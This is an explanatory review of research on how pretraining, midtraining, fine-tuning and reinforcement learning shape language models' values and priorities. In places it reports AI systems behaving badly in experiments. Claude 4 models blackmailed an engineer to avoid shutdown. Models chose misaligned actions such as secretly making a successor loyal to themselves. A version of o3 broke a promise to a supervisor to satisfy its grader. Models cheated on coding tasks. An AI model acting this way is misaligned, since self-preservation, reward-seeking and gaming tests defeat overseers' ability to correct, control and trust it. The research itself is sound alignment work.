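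Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, both kinds of institution ranked above both kinds of individual. Repetition could reverse this order, even without a new source. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two users supported the claim in a single table, the average shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government, which shows that the effect came mostly from repeated text rather than the number of sources.

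These conflicts were all in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much a government report affects a model during pretraining compared with a thousand forum posts. All 13 models had also gone through post-training, which may have affected their preference for official sources. Government agencies can also be wrong, and a model that always favoured them would repeat their errors.

Models are somewhat harder to mislead about a fact when they also know related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues chose 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. They also tested models on an average of eight related facts per question. For a question about who held an office, these might concern that person's career. When other participants in a simulated discussion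 gave misleading answers, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the roughly one-third of questions where its related knowledge was most reliable, and by 28.8 points where it was least reliable.

All the answers in that study were true, so it doesn't show whether a well-connected falsehood would be easier to dislodge. A model trained on a detailed conspiracy theory might also answer related questions consistently.

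### When consistency can favour the truth

If 40 pages give the correct date of a treaty and 60 pages are split evenly among 20 wrong dates, each wrong date appears on only three pages, and the correct date is by far the most common. A model can therefore produce the correct date based on frequency alone. Krestnikov's results suggest that a correct answer can gain a further advantage over scattered errors if it also follows from a rule the model has learned, as in arithmetic.

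If all 60 pages copy the same wrong date, the model sees the error more often than the truth. Evidence against the error must then come from other pages, such as ones showing that a signatory had died before that date. A model may learn from such connections between facts, but none of these experiments tests whether they can outweigh a common error in pretraining. These connections don't help against a false account that has its own matching dates, documents and explanations.

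Learning which pages are unreliable helps a model predict true claims on reliable pages and false claims on unreliable ones, and next-token prediction rewards both. A model can therefore become better at distinguishing truth from falsehood without becoming more likely to tell the truth.

Disputes about justice are harder still. Two legal traditions may disagree about whether a criminal sentence was unjust, even though each has consistent principles and many precedents. A model can learn to predict both, but because both are consistent, consistency is no basis for favouring either.

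## Does a model treat frequent concepts as important?

Frequency in the training text helps a model recall facts, but recall doesn't determine what the model selects as a main point or which view it prefers when two conflict. For example, a model that can predict how lawyers from two legal traditions would assess a criminal sentence may still favour one tradition when it has to choose, or mention neither when it summarises the case. Experiments on finished models have found fairly stable patterns in what they select and what they prefer, and frequency alone doesn't seem to explain either.

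### What survives in a short summary

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less space drops the least important information first. The documents were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

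For each kind of document, the team drew up questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. A model then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A topic's score is the share of those claims that the summary supports. If the full answer about side effects contains four claims and a 50-word summary supports one of them, side effects score 0.25 at that length. The team averaged each topic's score only over documents that covered it, so rare topics didn't score low just for being rare.

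In the medical abstracts, the trial's purpose and the condition it treated scored well even in 10-word summaries. The trial's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts reported adverse effects and 40 per cent reported biological markers, yet both topics appeared consistently in the summaries. A topic's frequency alone therefore didn't predict its salience.

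Frequency here means how common a topic is within one genre. Adverse effects are rare in these abstracts but may be very common in a pretraining corpus, which also contains patient leaflets, news reports and forum posts about medicines. The result is evidence that models don't simply summarise whatever a genre usually covers, but it doesn't show how pretraining frequency affects what they treat as important. Someone could test that on the older OLMo models in the study, because their training data is public.

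Each model was consistent in what it selected. When a model summarised the same medical abstract several times, agreement on which claims it included was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other documents, it was about 0.75. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini.

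But the models' own ratings of importance were a poor guide to what they included in their summaries. Trienes and colleagues prompted the models to rate the importance of each topic from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the content of the summaries. The average correlation was 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

Agreement with people was weaker still. The team had 18 experts rate the same topics, and the average correlation between their ratings and the models' summaries was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for summaries made of randomly selected text. Some models reached about 0.35. In one example, three physicians all gave statistical results the top rating of 5, while the corresponding score from the models' summaries was 2.5. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially on astrophysics, where the average correlation between their ratings was 0.16, compared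 with 0.60 for meetings. They rated topics without writing summaries, so they too might leave out some topics they call essential if limited to 20 words.

### From forced choices to a scale

A model can leave something out of a summary without choosing against it, so preference needs a separate test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and asked them to reply with only the letter of the one they would prefer. The team presented each pair in both orders and repeated each question, usually ten times, to estimate how often a model chose each description.

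To turn these choices into a scale, the team assumed that the value of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average, *μ*, with a spread, *σ*. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5 and large positive numbers approaching 1. Suppose freeing a wrongly convicted prisoner has an average of 1.2, keeping a court's promise to a witness has an average of 0.4, and *σ*² is 0.5 for both. The number in brackets is then 0.8, so the model should choose to free the prisoner about 79 per cent of the time. In practice, a computer works backwards from the observed choices, searching for the averages and spreads that best reproduce them.

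The average is the outcome's utility. It has meaning only relative to the other outcomes' utilities, because the predicted choices stay the same if 5 is added to every average, or if every average and every spread is doubled. A utility of 1.2 is therefore not an amount of importance stored in the model.

Such a scale can't fit choices that go in circles, as when a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth, and found that the largest models' choices formed circles in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

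The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates between lives. The team fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people from a given group:

utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, then saving ten people in the first has the same utility as saving one in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

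This ranking is hard to explain by frequency. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), the United States is one of the few countries mentioned very often in Olmo 2's corpus. If frequent mention raised the value a model gives to people's lives, American lives would rank near the top. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's corpus and post-training may have changed the ranking.

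Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they didn't test this.

### Do the rankings mean anything outside the test?

Answers to forced choices can depend on the labels, which is one reason to doubt them. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose A whichever outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of the scale. That supports their interpretation, although averaging would also hide a mere habit of choosing one letter.

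The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini otherwise changed little when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, used different labels or put long passages about software before the questions. The team also rephrased the question but kept the meaning of the outcomes the same. *Alignment Revisited*, a 2025 paper, makes a more demanding change by altering how an option itself is framed, for instance in a choice between medical treatments where one saves 100 people.

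Context can also change a model's preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models choose between sources with equivalent content. The models selected a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time if it was about medicine, but 19 per cent of the time if it was about computer vision. This is sensible, but it means that no single number can describe how much a model favours the journal. The models' stated preferences also often differed from their choices.

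In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether the rankings affect how well models work. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, using countries, religions, animal species and public policies. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, so they replicated the original finding of consistent preferences.

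They then gave the same models writing tasks framed as competitions, including essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

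| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to make a strong effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" practitioner | Written as a "skilled" practitioner | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no cause attached | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models did worse work for the harmful causes, so stakes sometimes matter, but the researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

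Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices in a questionnaire aren't evidence of a motive that affects behaviour elsewhere. But their experiment tested effort, and a human translator who strongly prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused. A model's forced-choice ranking of outcomes may therefore predict fairly well what it recommends when those outcomes conflict, but only poorly how hard it works towards them.

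### Comparing rankings with a corpus

Consistent rankings could still come from frequency. The closest test so far concerns fame. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data. They then asked two models trained on that data which name in a pair was more popular, and combined each model's answers into a ranking. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts.

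Part of that figure comes from the choice of names. For each of the five types, the team used the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names in a larger sample and left out those in between, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The correlation was 0.51 within the frequent group and 0.31 within the rare group. More importantly, a popularity ranking doesn't show which names a model values. A model can correctly rank a dictator as better known than a village doctor without preferring the dictator.

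Models may also use frequency as a shortcut when they are unsure of an answer. Countries with larger areas tend to be mentioned more often in Olmo 2's corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log mentions. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* proposes that a model can therefore judge which of two countries is larger fairly well by picking the more familiar one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a bias towards popular options in multiple-choice questions in every model family it tested. Larger Qwen models answered more accurately, but the bias remained strong. Both papers test judgments of fact, so a model that chooses a familiar name may be making a mistake rather than showing a preference.

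The best evidence that frequency affects value judgments comes from reward models, which developers train on people's choices between answers and then use to score answers during post-training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on prompts asking for the greatest, the best and the worst thing ever. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer. Common English words tended to score higher. Positive words are also more common in English, so the team checked whether the effect remained after accounting for how positive or negative each word was.

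| Question | Models that scored common words higher | After allowing for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. But a reward model with a similar preference for common words should score them lower as answers to the question about the worst thing, and most of the models scored them higher. More likely, common words score higher because they seem acceptable as answers to almost any question. The team also measured frequency in general English, not in the models' own training text.

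Variety may matter as well as frequency. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that models tended to prefer values with more varied arguments behind them. It measured variety by compressing the arguments, since repetitive text compresses more. This fits the popular idea that a concept gains importance from its many connections. But the arguments came from a collection of everyday dilemmas, so the correlation doesn't show that varied pretraining text produces the preference. The correlation was weakest for an OLMo model that had no clear preferences.

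Khan and colleagues compared a ranking that involves a value judgment with counts from pretraining corpora. They asked models which news outlets had higher journalistic standards, then searched ten corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". These counts alone didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few but ranked high.

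No published study seems to have directly compared how often a corpus mentions values such as justice, mercy and loyalty with how highly a model trained on that corpus ranks them. Some of the necessary data exists, because the models in *Utility Engineering* include two versions of Olmo 2, whose corpus researchers can search.

### Mention and endorsement

A simple count would also not distinguish praise from criticism. A document that mentions Fox News and journalistic standards may be praising the network or attacking it. Suppose a corpus mentions cruelty 10,000 times, and 90 per cent of those mentions condemn it while the rest approve. It mentions mercy 1,000 times, and 90 per cent of those mentions praise it while the rest object. Cruelty would rank first by total mentions, and it would still rank first if only favourable mentions were counted, by 1,000 to 900.

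A model that predicts this corpus well learns both how often each topic comes up and what people think of it. Before a passage mentions either topic, the model should assign cruelty ten times the probability of mercy. Once the passage is about cruelty, it should assign condemnation a probability of 0.9. Because cruelty comes up more often, the model also has ten times as many examples of how people judge it. Frequency can therefore make a model better at predicting that people condemn something.

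Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured attitudes in real training data. They sampled documents from the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used a language model to classify each document's position on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the overall stance is

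(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

In the invented corpus, cruelty would score (1,000 − 9,000)/10,000, or −0.8, and mercy would score +0.8. The score does not depend on how much text there is about each topic.

To measure the models' own stances, the team asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They used 72 versions of each statement and prompt, and collected 30 answers to each version. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those of the training data at 0.88. Most of the base models already showed this relationship.

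This suggests that models learn both how often people discuss a topic and which way their opinions lean. But the study covered only eight issues, and because its three corpora had very similar stances, it can't show what would happen if a corpus leaned the other way. Testing that would require altering the training data.

### Can a distribution over text show what people endorse?

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that learning from text has a deeper limit. The paper treats a language model as a probability distribution over strings of words, fitted to human writing. It gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in present-day America: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

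The first statement is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The third is also true, but at a party it would be offensive to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the corpus, however, all three are patterns of words that occur together. "Nurse" often appears with "hospital" because of its meaning and with "she" because of who currently does the job, and the training objective rewards a model for learning either link. The probabilities don't indicate which patterns people think are acceptable to act on.

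One reply is that people also write down their attitudes. They complain about being mistaken for a nurse, publish advice against stereotyping and describe characters who are embarrassed by such assumptions. These texts come from the same distribution, so a model that predicts them must learn something about which assumptions people object to. Ceron and colleagues' results support this reply, since the base models they studied had picked up political attitudes from text alone.

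Resnik acknowledges that models might learn these distinctions from text, and has no proof that they don't. But Resnik wouldn't accept a model's answers to direct questions as evidence that they do. Resnik cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked openly, yet still showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect. The agree-or-disagree statements that Ceron and colleagues used are direct questions of this kind.

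Both sides can be right, because a model can predict that someone will object to an assumption and still make that assumption itself. For example, if a guest in a novel assumes that a woman in a dress is a nurse, a good model should predict her annoyed reply. The same model should also predict "she" as the next pronoun when another story introduces a nurse without a name.

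## Do a finished model's priorities come from pretraining or from later training?

A base model can predict both a stereotype and the objection to it. Comparing a finished model with its corpus can't show which stage of training led it to favor one over the other, so researchers have to change the text at one stage, keep the other stages the same and compare the resulting models. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly with text about how AI systems behave or with answers to political questions.

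### What base models can already judge

Pretraining supplies moral judgments as well as the fairness directions that probes find in base models. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, extracted such judgments from four base models without giving the models human answers to learn from. In one question about justice, a speaker claims to deserve a new car from their boss because they clean her house every day, and the model judges whether that is reasonable.

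When the team asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was right about 58 per cent of the time on questions about justice and duty, and guessing would give 50. The team then used a method that starts with random true-or-false labels for a few questions and searches for a better set of labels for all of them. The score to maximise is roughly

Σ ln *P*(label *i* | all the other labelled questions) − a penalty for contradictions

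A set of labels gets a high score if the model can predict each label from the others. If the model has learned what people consider fair, labels that follow fairness should therefore score highly. Accuracy rose to about 80 per cent in the small Llama and 94 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Questions that required comparing how pleasant two outcomes were remained hard, and the small model answered 60 per cent of them correctly.

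A "correct" answer is one that crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain mostly agreed on. The questions were public for years before the test, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Still, the jump from 58 to 80 per cent suggests that the small model had learned much more about these people's judgments than its ordinary answers showed. Later training can therefore change which judgments a model acts on without teaching them from scratch.

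### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct test of pretraining's influence concerns text about AI. Web text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on such text becomes more likely to behave like the AIs it describes.

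The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and of villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written articles, stories and textbook chapters. These described AI systems that behaved badly for one model and AI systems that behaved well for the other.

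The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions. For example, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 scenarios, and none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

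| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios without matching documents suggests that the model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions. The ordinary model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that web text inclines models to misbehave, because random choices would give 50. The filtered model's lower rate is better evidence that the usual discussion of AI has some effect.

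The difference between 51 and 9 per cent came from how the AI in the documents acted and why, not from the number of mentions. Both sets made up the same share of the corpus and discussed similar situations, and many of the documents about well-behaved AI also described a harmful action, which the AI considered and rejected. The experiment tests a distinction like the one between mentioning cruelty and approving of it.

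Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: about 4 billion tokens of conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this, when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

The harm from the other set of documents, which described badly behaved AI, didn't last. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The team suggests that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if its training data has already included examples of it.

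The timing of the positive documents made little difference. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the end of base training came within two percentage points, after post-training, of one trained on about ten times as many throughout. Training on these documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks of general ability by 2 to 4 points. However, each version came from a single training run, and the test, choosing between two written options, is much simpler than acting over a long task. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

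### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents under conditions closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a base model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with worked examples and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but without any safety training.

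On the two-option scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. This order did not hold in more realistic tests. In five of seven chat tests, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception, the positive and negative versions did about equally well. In the other two, the positive version blackmailed less in a fictional scenario, but the negative version gave better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

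Both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient, loosely meaning that the topic came up more readily. A model trained on many stories about AI systems choosing between honesty and deception may recognise such a choice sooner, whichever option the systems in the stories chose. Reinforcement learning might then teach it good behaviour more efficiently.

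The idea fits the result in the smaller models, where training on text about bad behaviour seemed to help post-training. But the experiment had no comparison model trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so the benefit could come from the extra training rather than the topic. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising a test. In that case, better scores wouldn't mean better behaviour outside tests.

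The negative result is also limited, because the researchers tried only one kind of document at one point in training, and safety training might have strengthened or weakened the documents' effect. The amount of text is probably not the main reason the two experiments disagree, because 500 million tokens were enough to have an effect in the smaller models. The experiments differ more in their post-training and in how realistic their tests were.

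### How little it takes to reverse a priority

Whether a model keeps a priority from midtraining depends heavily on what the later examples leave open. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews with the fewest runs and never mentions cost. Others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

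The models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both policies picked the same crew, so the examples taught the task without showing the reason for each choice. Midtraining settled which policy the models usually followed when the two disagreed. In those cases, the version of the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on text about the charter followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, while the version midtrained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

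The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and profit-seeking from 92 to 46. The midtraining had used 190 million tokens, thousands of times more text than the 164 examples. But the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both policies equally well, so the 164 were the only examples that favoured one over the other.

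In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still endorsed it about as often as before. It had also kept its knowledge of the rules. Only its decisions had changed, so anyone who judged its priorities from a chat would have missed the difference.

The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 machine-written texts during midtraining. It scored 60.2 per cent on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. Training on 5,000 general examples of helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7 per cent. Training on the same number of coding examples left it at 65.2 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Every model in the comparison had been trained on the compassion texts, so the drop might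 be a general effect of helpfulness training on Llama models rather than the loss of a value learned in midtraining.

### What example answers set

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers to users' requests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed by Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through this stage and the next. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

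Supervised examples changed the answers quickly. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the training examples. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

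Neither collection was meant to teach a view of immigration. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the WildChat answers and tended to avoid taking sides. A neutral answer may also reflect caution more than a balanced opinion, and the classification can't distinguish the two.

The next stage uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a pair is

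*L* = −ln *σ*(*β*[ln(*P*(preferred)/*P*₀(preferred)) − ln(*P*(rejected)/*P*₀(rejected))])

*P*₀ is the probability an answer had before this stage, and *β* is a constant. Suppose both answers start at 0.2, and training raises the preferred one to 0.3 and lowers the rejected one to 0.1. The expression in square brackets is then ln 1.5 − ln 0.5, or 1.10, and with *β* = 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.288. Training on this pair pushes the model towards supporting immigration if the preferred answer supports it and the rejected one opposes it, but towards writing more clearly if both support it and the preferred one is just clearer.

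In two widely used collections, the two answers in most pairs expressed similar values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that such data causes "minimal to no value drift", which is slightly too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the team wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO increased the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, an older method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed that support. These results suggest that supervised examples had more influence here partly because the answers in the usual preference pairs seldom differ in values. The order of the stages doesn't by itself make supervised examples more powerful.

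The study measured changes from the base model onwards and didn't vary the pretraining text, so it can show how quickly post-training changes an opinion, but not where the original opinion came from.

### When the training answers disagree

Real collections of answers contain more than one opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reproduces the balance of opinions in the answers it is trained on. They used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

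Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then went through five training paths. One was supervised training alone. The others added DPO, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both in either order. The result was an agreement score:

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. A model that gives 40 Democratic answers and 10 Republican ones scores 0.8.

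On questions that the training had covered in other words, all five paths exaggerated the majority. One reason is that a model that has learned to give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 will give that answer every time if it always picks the most likely one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models still exaggerated the majority when the team used the full probabilities. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models also moved towards the majority, but less far.

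A second round of supervised training could undo the result. The team took 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each again. All of them returned to an even balance when each side's answers made up 40 to 60 per cent of the new training set. With DPO, a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, so a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore the balance with any mixture of answers.

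Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. When the team told balanced models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer, those that had been balanced from the first stage switched on 58 per cent of the relevant questions, while those that had started out partisan switched on only 5 to 7 per cent. Liu and colleagues also found that a partisan model could pass on its leanings to a smaller one through its answers to school mathematics problems, which contain no opinions.

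### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can give a model a priority that nobody recommended in the text it was trained on. In this stage a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each answer. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader checks. As long as both lead to the same answers, nobody can tell from its behaviour which one it is doing.

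In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the model on invented news articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. If the copies then behave differently, that shows whose wishes the model follows.

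The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
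| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

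Both copies had learned from the documents that leadership and the grader disagreed, but the run changed which of them the model followed. The increase was weaker or uncertain in some other coding tasks, and the results don't describe the public version of o3, which had gone through safety training. But they are good evidence that a long run of rewards can reorder a model's priorities without changing what it has learned about honesty.

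### Anthropic's written constitution

Companies also try to set a model's priorities with written principles. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training work at Anthropic that began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers concluded that where safety training gave no guidance, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the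 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They therefore tried to change those expectations by training base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Together, the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Training that explained why an action was right reduced misconduct more than training that only showed the right action. Training on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaved well, reduced the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large.

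Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found that its documents had little lasting effect. This may be because the effects last longer when later rewards favour the same behaviour as the documents. Anthropic followed its documents with examples and rewards that favoured harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded only success at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The content also differed, since Anthropic's documents explained a specific character in detail, and no experiment has yet swapped the two sets while keeping everything else the same.

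### A division of labour

A model's priorities build on what it learns in pretraining. It learns concepts, a good deal about how people judge actions, and what behavior to expect from different kinds of characters, including AI systems. These expectations influence the model most in situations that later training didn't cover, as in the blackmail tests. A small amount of midtraining can shift them, and midtraining can also determine which of two motives a model learns from examples that fit both.

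Supervised examples have the strongest demonstrated effect on the opinions a model gives when asked, at least on topics the examples cover. Preference training can shift those opinions further if the paired answers express different ones. Reinforcement learning changes how the model tries to succeed, and can favour whatever the grader rewards even when the model has learned that its developers want something else.

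The relative sizes of these contributions aren't fixed. In the trading experiment, midtraining determined about 90 per cent of the choices or very few of them, depending on 164 examples. So there is no general answer to the question of what fraction of a finished model's sense of justice comes from pretraining.

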